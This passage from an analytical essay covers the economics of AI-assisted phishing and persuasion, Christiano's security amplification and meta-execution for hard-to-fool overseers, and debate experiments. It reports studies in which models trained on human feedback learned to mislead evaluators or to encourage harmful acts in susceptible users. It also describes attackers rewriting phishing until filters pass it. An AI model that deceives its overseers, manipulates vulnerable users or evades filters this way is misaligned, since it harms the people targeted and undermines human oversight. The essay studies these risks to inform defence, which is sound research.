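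These ratios depend heavily on how much human work the model assumes. It assumes 30 minutes of expert time per email, although the experts in the experiment sent everyone the same one. It also assumes 15 minutes for each generic email, which makes bulk phishing look unprofitable even though its main advantage is that everyone gets the same text. If a generic email costs only the one cent needed to send it, it earns about 36 cents at the median conversion rate, compared with $1.63 for an automated personal email. Personalisation then makes each email between four and five times as profitable, which is still a strong reason to use it.

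### Phishing detection by language models

Language models can also screen emails for phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave two models 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones and asked how suspicious each was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. It caught every phishing email written by an AI model or a human expert and missed only some of the ordinary phishing. GPT-4o flagged 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment and 11% of the legitimate ones.

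A filter that stopped 97.25% of automated personal emails would raise the attacker's cost per click in Braunschweig from 40 cents to about $15, which is more than a click is worth even at the highest conversion rate. The university's commercial filter, however, flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that Claude's false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate email would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1% of email is phishing, so even a 1% rate of false alarms would produce about as many wrong warnings as right ones.

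Attackers would also adapt. Heiding and Lermen point out that criminals can use the same models as defenders and rewrite an email until it passes. If one draft in 36 gets past the filter, and an attacker can write and test each draft privately for a cent, a message that passes costs about 36 cents extra. The cost per click would then be about $4 instead of $15, provided that those messages are just as persuasive. Both experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have probably improved both the emails and the filters.

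Screening also costs money, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $3 to $9 per thousand emails for three large models at 2025 prices. They calculate that at the lowest conversion rate, screening is worthwhile if phishing makes up at least 0.69% to 2.56% of email, depending on the model. These thresholds fit their formula only if every phishing email gets a click. At a 10% click rate, they would be ten times higher, far above the estimated 1% of email that is phishing. At the highest conversion rate, the corrected thresholds are about 0.5% to 1.9%, so screening could just about pay for itself. An organisation that stands to lose more than $136 from a click has a much stronger case for screening.

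### What remains of Herley's argument

Automated spear phishing is still non-scalable by Herley's definition, since twice as many personal emails take twice as much computation. But the definition describes only how fast the cost grows with the number of emails. His conclusion that most people are safe also requires the cost per person to be high, and that cost has fallen from dollars to cents.

Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives a condition for when an attacker can skip target selection and attack everyone:

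*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

Here *C* is the cost of one attack and *G* is the profit from a viable target after that cost, so *G* + *C* is the payment, for example $136. To break even with hand-written emails at US wages, the attacker needs at least one recipient in 34 to pay. With automated emails at four cents each, one in 3,400 is enough. At the Braunschweig click rates and the three conversion rates above, between one in 1,700 and one in 130 recipients would pay after an automated email, and between one in 690 and one in 52 after a hand-written one. On these figures, an attacker who doesn't select targets makes money with automated emails but loses money with hand-written ones at all three conversion rates.

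The same change exposes people with less to lose. At the median conversion rate, a hand-written email at US wages is worth sending only if a successful fraud brings in more than about $710, compared with $17 for an automated email.

Even when attacking everyone would lose money, a lower cost per email makes it profitable to target more people. In an example from Herley's paper, an attacker scores people by how promising they look and ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. The attacker can choose from a million people, of whom 100 are viable and would each pay $136. At $4.04 per email, the most profitable plan is to write to about 25 people, only one of whom is likely to be viable. At four cents, the attacker is no better at picking victims, but wasted emails cost so much less that the most profitable plan is to write to about 67,000 people, including 62 of the 100 who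 are viable.

One defence Herley suggested was to create phantom targets, such as fake bank accounts, that waste attackers' effort. Cheap attempts also weaken this defence, because a decoy that wastes four cents deters attackers much less than one that wastes several minutes of a person's time.

Herley's argument holds up best on what happens after the victim clicks. A thief with a bank password still has to get the money out, and banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by a method that nobody can reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices. Herley cites this as the reason stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

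Cheaper phishing does not increase the supply of mules. A gang with 100 mules who can each move money twice can empty 200 accounts, whether it has stolen 1,000 passwords or 100,000. Heiding and colleagues assume that the same share of clicks yields money however large the campaign is, and they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money. They acknowledge that this omission probably makes their profit estimates too high.

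Some frauds don't need money mules because the victim may send the money directly, often after a long exchange of messages, which a language model can now conduct. Carlini and colleagues describe another method, in which a model reads everything on a hacked computer to find secrets the owner would pay to keep private. Criminals still use human labour alongside the models. Reuters journalists who worked with Heiding and Lermen investigated scam factories in Southeast Asia, where abducted people were forced to use language models to defraud others.

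Heiding and Lermen cite FBI data showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. With more than 147,000 victims, the average loss was about $33,000, some 240 times the $136 average payment in the profit model. We can't use the total to estimate what an average phishing email earns or how much AI contributed, because it covers many kinds of fraud and people may be more likely to report large losses. But if even a few clicks lead to losses of around $33,000, the average payment could be well above $136.

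### Months of work on one target

Herley argued that targeted attacks need valuable targets to be profitable. The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026 is an extreme example. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, attributes it to North Korean hackers. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), the hackers spent months working their way into the company's systems and took $6.34 billion on 29 October.

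Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the hackers combined the interview with a tampered developer tool and also used one of Binance's internal AI tools before the theft. A fake interview takes far more work than a phishing email, and it has to suit the target's profession and ambitions.

Even a very large effort would have cost little compared with the proceeds. A hypothetical team of 50 people, working full time for six months at $50 an hour, would have cost about $2.5 million. The theft brought in about 2,500 times as much. Even if the thieves kept only a tenth of the money, they could afford about 250 such attempts for each success.

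Cashing out also differs here because no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, although the thieves still have to find someone who will accept coins that investigators are tracing. Binance says it has replenished 98% of the affected assets for its customers, but that figure doesn't show how much the thieves lost.

Automated phishing at four cents an email makes little difference to a group that can spend months targeting one company. It mainly affects people who were never worth a criminal's time before.

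## Conversations optimised to change people's minds

A phishing email has to work at the first reading. In a conversation, a persuader can answer objections and try another argument when the first one fails, as attacker models do with their targets. But the searches that find jailbreaks depend on repeated attempts that each take little effort, and an attacker can't make such attempts on a person.

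### Why people are harder to search than models

An attacker can open a new chat with a model after every failure, and the model starts afresh. A person who has refused once remembers it, so a second attempt is harder. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes how repeated pressure makes people defend their freedom to choose, and how hearing the same argument too often makes them resistant to it.

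Testing persuasion attempts on people is also slow and expensive. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants earned $2.50 for each round of text conversation with a persuasive AI system, and the median round took just over nine minutes. At those rates, the 10,000 tries that Best-of-N jailbreaking allowed per request would cost $25,000 and take more than 1,500 hours.

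A tester also learns less from each attempt to persuade a person than from each attack on a chatbot. Anyone can see whether a chatbot gave a forbidden answer, but a person who agrees after a conversation might have agreed anyway. Suppose one script persuades 10% of people and another persuades 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a tester needs about 3,800 people for each script, at a total cost of about $19,000. That compares only two scripts, whereas gradient search compares 512 candidates at every step.

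An attacker can get around this in several ways. They can try each version on different people and then use the best one on someone else, just as suffixes found on one model sometimes work on another. They can use a language model to simulate people, which costs little and lets them reset the simulated people after each attempt. They can also collect people's ratings or reactions once and train a model to predict them.

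Simulated people can mislead the searcher. *DiPS* (2026) compares three methods of persuading residents to evacuate, first on simulated residents and then on people playing residents. The overall acceptance rate was similar in both tests, but the methods ranked differently. The paper's own method worked well on people and poorly in the simulation, so a searcher relying on the simulation would have dropped it.

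### What optimisation added in a study of 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) is the largest test on real people. In it, 19 language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, but it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

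The average effect was 9.4 points. The table shows how much each kind of optimisation added and how the models' share of accurate factual claims changed.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points | Change in accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 | rose with size in open models |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 | −12.5 |
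| Reward model picks replies, open models | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | 0.6 | not given |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | not given |

The reward model is the closest counterpart to a jailbreak search. To build it, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. Over seven turns, the model wrote 84 to 140 candidates, and the person saw seven. At $2.50 each, the training conversations would be a one-time cost of about $140,000 for an attacker.

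This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. It helped commercial models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to leave much choice. Personal information added very little, although it is so useful in phishing.

Using all their results, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, 6.5 more than the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at first, the effect would be 26.5 points, compared with an average of 15.2. These are large effects for political persuasion, but optimisation increased persuasion much less than it increases the success of attacks on models. The average condition had 59% of the estimated effect of the best one, whereas Best-of-N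 sampling raised the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.6% of requests to 78%.

The gains came mostly from making more factual claims. The most persuasive combinations made 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive.

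### Training on human judgement

A developer can run a similar search without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and training pushes the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers, training may lead the main model to produce the kinds of wrong answer they approve, which are bad inputs for the raters.

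In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the results, allowing up to three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved wrong answers 24 percentage points more often and faulty programs 18 points more often. Some answers cited invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed the few simple tests that the evaluators tended to write.

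These figures are no longer strong evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but it remains unknown how readily ordinary training finds misleading answers.

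In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to win approval from users simulated by other models. In conversations resembling therapy, some users approved when the model encouraged them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

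Herley argues that targeted attackers struggle to tell who is worth attacking. In this experiment, the model learned to identify the susceptible 2% of users during training, without anyone looking for them. But these users were unusually easy to recognise, because the researchers had asked another model to write background details implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people may be harder to recognise.

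*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later trained models on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, while votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Nobody knows whether real customers would have bought more. The reward model in the *Science* study is better evidence that training on human reactions finds more persuasive messages, because it learned from real conversations and the researchers tested it on new people.

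### Models against paid human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested whether models could persuade people to choose answers that earned them less money. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. As they answered, a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, argued for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question.

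People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 78% when a human argued for the right answer and 82% when Claude did. It fell to 62% when a human argued for a wrong answer and 55% when Claude did. Claude's misleading arguments therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders' did. In a follow-up with partly different questions, misleading arguments from DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75% to 58%.

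The quiz also showed people growing suspicious of Claude. On the first question, they followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's, but this lead shrank by about one point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had seen through such an attempt and stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human persuader made no significant difference. A failed deception therefore made people less likely to follow Claude later, an effect that an attacker can avoid by starting a new chat.

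A larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), has since compared newer models with more skilled people. It collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and used the same scale of 0 to 100. The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the models.

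The models' lead came from speed. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. An attacker restricted to short messages would probably lose most of this advantage, though a model would still be much cheaper than a debater at £30 an hour or a canvasser at £140.

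### Decay and repeated exposure

The effect of one conversation fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2026 study five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

An attacker might repeat the message to make up for this. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

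The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

Part of the reason is that few conversations gave the chatbot an opportunity to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers had added features that steered users towards economic topics. Even for people who received at least one persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats had offered the most opportunities received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose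 chats had offered the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. A passing mention, typically about 54 words long, seems to persuade much less than a whole conversation on the subject.

Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, these users also rated theirs as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also lose more users and make the campaign easier for outsiders to detect. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which may have made them warier than ordinary users.

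### From opinions to actions

An attacker usually needs someone to act, and people's opinions may be a poor predictor of their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

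The versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Arguing with facts had one of the largest effects on opinion but the smallest on signing, which it raised by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. The two effects were almost uncorrelated in both experiments, but with only 15 and eight versions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. An attacker who wanted signatures might therefore not have got more of them by optimising for changed opinions.

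The signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The models got them to act on a view they held, which is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, participants had a conversation about Save the Children and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But participants were paid about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their time cost £2, more than nine times what the model raised. A real fundraiser could ask for more than £1, but would also have to find people willing to listen.

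Models can also steer purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Labelling the books as sponsored reduced the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias.

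However, most participants evidently cared little which book they got, and people who don't mind which option they take are easy to steer. When offered $1 instead of the book they had chosen, about two thirds took the dollar, regardless of how they had shopped. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5 percentage points fewer of those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book.

Personal information can be worth far more than a dollar to a fraudster, and a person who reveals it saves a spear phisher the work of looking for it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 502 people each talked to one of 12 chatbots, built from three models and four sets of instructions. However, revealing personal information in a chat is very different from sending money to a criminal.

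### The price of an opinion

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on social media advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including five cents of computation, each conversation cost $3.68. In their survey experiment, support for an immigration policy was about 5 percentage points higher five weeks after a conversation, so they divided $3.68 by 0.05 and got $74 per persuaded voter. Recruiting people through a survey platform reduced this to $48.

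Computation made up only 1% to 2% of these costs. The rest paid for people's attention, so cheaper models would hardly change the price. More persuasive models could lower it, but even the best combination in the Science study had less than twice the average effect.

Chen and colleagues estimate that political video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, which would make the chatbot cheaper. But they assumed that chatbots would work as well in the real world as in the survey, while videos would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest figure from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

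All these prices are for shifting an average across many people. For $74, an attacker gets about 20 conversations, each with a different person, and doesn't care which of them changes their mind. An attacker who needs to persuade one particular person can only retry that person, and the quiz results suggest that each failed attempt can make the next one harder. Spending 20 times as much on the same target therefore doesn't buy 20 independent chances.

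The actions in these experiments were also mild. People signed petitions, gave away part of a small bonus or picked a different book, and the closest they came to harming themselves was losing a little money in a quiz. None of these studies measured how often a conversation would get an employee to hand over a password or an official to leak a document.

An attacker who needs to persuade only one of many people falls in between. If each of 500 employees had an independent 0.5% chance of complying, the attacker would have a 92% chance of persuading at least one. At $3.68 per conversation, trying all 500 would cost less than $2,000, though somebody might raise the alarm first. But the 0.5% is invented. Without a measured figure, we can estimate the cost of changing average opinion but not the cost of getting someone to take a harmful action.

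## A proposal to make bad inputs exponentially harder to find

AI developers use human judgement to train their models, so they have their own reason to care how easily people can be misled. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed "security amplification", a way to combine fallible people, or models that imitate them, into a system that is much harder to mislead than any one of them.

Christiano assumed that anyone's judgement fails on some inputs, because those inputs are deceptive, threatening or simply strange. A model that learns to imitate people inherits these failures, since an input that makes a person behave badly would have the same effect on a good imitation. Training a model to win people's approval is riskier, because the training can become a search for their weaknesses.

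He considered measuring a system's security by the share of inputs that are bad, but preferred to measure it by how hard a bad input is to find. If the search takes exponentially long, nobody will find one in practice. Taking a majority vote among copies of the same evaluator doesn't make the search harder, because an argument that fools one copy will fool the others as well. The vote does reduce random errors. If three copies each make independent mistakes 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time.

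### Why each round should multiply the difficulty

In each round of security amplification, many copies of an evaluator work together slowly, and the group is harder to attack than any single copy. The developer then trains one fast model to imitate the group, and copies of that model form the next group.

Christiano wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack rather than add a fixed amount to it. If each round doubles the difficulty, ten rounds make an attack 1,024 times as hard to find, so one that cost $1,000 to find at the start would cost about $1 million. If each round only added the original difficulty again, the same attack would cost $11,000 after ten rounds.

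Training a fast model after each round keeps the defender's work from multiplying too. If each group consults its evaluator 100 times per decision, ten rounds without the fast models would take 100^10, or 10^20, consultations per decision.

But training adds weaknesses of its own. Adversarial suffixes, for example, work on a trained network even though they would not fool a person. Christiano expected his method to remove only the failures that came from people, so the training method would still limit how secure the final model could be.

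He later suggested a way to measure the difficulty, in *Universality and security amplification*. Imagine someone who writes queries at random, using many different strategies but not trying to cause harm. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that this process produces the query *Q*, the query's complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*)

With logarithms to base 2, a query that turns up once in 1,024 samples has a complexity of 10, and each doubling of the number of samples needed adds 1. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but he did not feel as safe assuming this of 10^30 queries. Going from 100 million to 10^30 takes about 73 doublings.

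A test could reach the lower figure. One person who writes a query every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce about 2 million. Christiano guessed that choosing queries with a little selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. At 50 times as often, ten people could do the equivalent of 100 million random queries in a year.

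These counts measure how rare attacks are, which can be very different from how hard they are to find. Zou and colleagues' gradient search scored only about 256,000 candidates per suffix, a tiny fraction of those possible, though many of the others may have worked too. A persuader with a good model of its target might likewise need far fewer tries than random sampling would. Christiano was sure that his definition was not the right one.

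### Meta-execution

Christiano proposed that the group work by meta-execution, in which no single evaluator sees the whole input. Each evaluator reads a short text in which labels stand for parts it has not opened. It can open one of these parts, send a question to a fresh copy of itself, or answer the question it was asked.

For example, the question "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" may lead to the sub-question "when did [a] happen?" One evaluator can ask the sub-question without opening [a], and another can answer it without knowing that the original question was about the Depression.

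An attacker controls only the input to the whole system. What each evaluator sees also depends on the other evaluators, which try not to pass on anything that could mislead, so the attacker has to overcome their precautions as well.

Sub-questions should also be simpler than the questions they come from, because many different questions lead to the same sub-question. Someone asking whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu also needs to know when [a] happened. To make this precise, Christiano assumed that half the queries in his random process are sub-questions of other random queries. If each query has *N* sub-questions, then

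µ(*Q*′) ≥ (µ(*Q*₁) + µ(*Q*₂) + …) / 2*N*

where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on are all the queries that lead to the sub-question *Q*′. With *N* = 16, the sub-question is simpler than the attacker's query if these queries are together more than 32 times as likely as the attacker's query alone. This means that the sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about where it came from. If the group can keep splitting every query until the pieces are simpler than the simplest attack on an individual, no evaluator ever sees an attack.

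### Three test cases

Christiano applied the method to three imaginary weaknesses, while warning that he couldn't argue convincingly that it would fix any of them.

In Christiano's first case, an evaluator fails whenever it reads or thinks of a magic phrase, such as "not playing solitaire". The defender doesn't know the phrase, so can't filter it out. Against a single evaluator, the attacker only has to send the phrase. Under meta-execution, the message arrives as a label for a string of characters. Different copies of the evaluator each read one word and answer questions about it, and others work out the meaning from the answers, so no copy reads the three words together. The copies also vary their wording at random. The attacker must now create a situation in which the copies are likely to produce the phrase themselves. This should be much harder for an unusual phrase, but Christiano conceded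 that the method could not protect an evaluator that fails on something as common as "one more".

Another evaluator is persuaded by an unreasonably compelling argument, one that convinces people without giving them good grounds. An attacker facing a single reader needs an argument that persuades when read as a whole. In meta-execution, evaluators instead ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], then judge whether the sequence of steps should have convinced them. To pass these checks, the argument might contain a step that remains misleading when other evaluators break it down further, or its outline might look sounder than it is.

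The last case is a broken intuition. People answer some questions immediately, without being able to explain the answer or break it into parts, and a few of these answers may be badly wrong. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally. An attacker can exploit this in a single person just by asking the question. A group can consider many variants of the question, look for reasons to distrust this kind of intuition, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. The attacker then needs a scenario in which people give the same wrong answer to most variants and see no reason to doubt it.

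### Arguments that survive every review

Christiano saw that an argument might convince an evaluator, still look convincing in an outline of the evaluation, and keep looking convincing in an outline of every further review. He called this a fixed point. Attacking the system could then never be harder than finding such an argument. If finding one takes 1,000 times as much effort as fooling a single person, and each round of review doubles the effort an attack requires, more rounds stop helping after about ten.

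He struggled to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure it would count as a failure, since an argument that survives every review may simply be a good one. Later experiments produced something close to a counterexample. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests in which people argued for right and wrong answers to physics questions by breaking their arguments into smaller claims. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, even though almost every step was correct.

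Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number whose prime factors nobody knows. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number *X* and claims that the large number has no prime factors below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which.

Such an argument is not a true fixed point, because an evaluator that examined the faulty step closely enough would reject it. But if an argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, checking 100 steps at random finds the flaw only 1% of the time. Building such an argument also takes little searching. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, and doesn't need to know which of these claims are false. The attacker therefore has the easier task, which is the opposite of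 what security amplification is meant to achieve.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One model divides its argument into claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The first model must then show that a particular estimate is wrong. If neither can find the flaw, the estimator wins, so an argument no longer succeeds just because its flaw is hard to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent. However, the method also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions depend on the exact probabilities of many claims.

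### What evaluators lose by seeing only pieces

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a similar division of work on people. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were very likely true or very likely false. They supported each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

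The method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones with the best settings, which were chosen after the results were known. Judges who saw a claim without a supporting argument did no better than chance, so the steps helped. But with a less favourable setting, the method accepted eight or nine of the false claims.

Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that they were adults, but no short quotation did. If judges see only fragments, an attacker can mislead them by choosing which fragments they see, without finding a special phrase or a brilliant argument.

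Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raised a more general version of this problem in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). He had earlier pointed out that a good translator cannot explain everything that goes into translating a sentence, so a group in which nobody reads the whole sentence translates worse. Christiano accepted this loss and was willing to rely on an "impoverished overseer" that could answer only the billion most common queries, provided enough copies could still reason well together and learn the rest from outside sources.

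Dai replied that people also rely on unexplained knowledge to understand what someone wants and to notice when a request is ambiguous. Without it, the system would take requests too literally and not realise its mistake. It could try to learn this knowledge from other people, but the same problem would return, because small pieces leave out what the system needs to learn and large pieces give an attacker a chance to corrupt the people it is learning from.

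In the discussion that followed, Christiano said that his method had to prevent only attempts to escape correction, not honest mistakes. That limit is reasonable for his purposes, but an operator still loses money when a system misreads a request and pays a fraudster. *Towards formalizing universality* frames the broader question as whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

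### Weaknesses outside the method's reach

Security amplification makes bad inputs harder to find, so it doesn't protect against attackers who don't need to search for them. An attacker who has secretly trained a model to misbehave when given a password already knows the password, and one who can break into the computers running the system can bypass its decisions.

The attacker may also be able to misuse the group without misleading any of its members. One critic compared this to a hacking technique that makes a program run pieces of its own code in a harmful order. Each evaluator might perform a harmless step while the group carries out the attacker's instructions. Limiting what each evaluator sees would then make the attack harder to notice.

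*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that one adversarial sub-question could "infect" the answers to the rest. In the proposal's favour, the evaluators have a reason not to ask questions that would make them fail, whereas ordinary training for approval rewards a model for exploiting its evaluator.

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution alone can't work, although he still found the basic approach plausible. Security amplification is therefore a goal without a proven method, and the factor of 1,024 is what success would look like.

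### Are people secure enough to start with?

The method also needs a starting evaluator that rarely fails. Suppose a decision involves 1,000 sub-questions and a single failure spoils it. If each sub-question has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure, the decision is almost certain to go wrong. If the chance is one in 100 million, the decision goes wrong about once in 100,000 times.

Christiano thought people were "relatively secure", and so a good enough starting point, because other people cannot reliably exploit them. But this is evidence only about attackers with human abilities. Two years of expert review gave similar grounds for trusting HAWK, and then a new kind of searcher broke it.

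Dai questioned this kind of reasoning shortly before Christiano published the proposal. Christiano wanted systems to withstand any attacker no smarter than the best AI that the available computers could run. Dai knew of only two ways to secure a system: proving it secure, or finding its flaws before the attacker does. He saw no way to state Christiano's condition precisely enough for a proof, and thought a search for flaws would fail against an attacker even slightly smarter than the defenders. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he has since suggested that defending people against AI persuasion may require a theory of how philosophical reasoning works, which could take decades to develop.

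To refute Christiano's assumption, a persuader would have to reliably make careful people behave badly even when they expect an attack, using only the short, isolated questions that evaluators see in meta-execution. AI models have already changed more opinions than human experts in experiments, but that isn't enough to refute the assumption. Short questions would probably offer some protection, since models lost their lead over practised debaters when their replies had to be short and slow, but those experiments didn't involve harmful actions.

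Meta-execution also lacks the protection people get from remembering earlier attempts, because each copy of an evaluator starts afresh. An attacker who could query the system, or a good imitation of its evaluators, could therefore test thousands of short questions without raising suspicion.

If better persuaders only reduced the search needed to find bad inputs, more rounds could in principle make up for it. About ten extra doublings would offset a thousandfold reduction in the search needed to fool one evaluator. But if a persuader could find short questions that mislead almost any careful person, splitting the input would no longer keep attacks away from the evaluators, and further rounds would have no secure starting point.

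## What defenders gain from more computation and more layers

Christiano wanted each round of his method to multiply the attacker's search cost. Developers can also raise that cost in more ordinary ways, by training a model on attacks, letting it reason for longer, adding filters, patching weaknesses, banning accounts and limiting what a successful attack can do. Each measure costs money or inconveniences honest users, so its value depends on how much it raises the attacker's search cost in return.

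### Training models on attacks

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared the computation that attackers and defenders need. The study used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most were classifiers that decided, for example, whether an email was spam. Three attack programs, including gradient search, added a short string to make the model change a correct answer.

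Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, gradient search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

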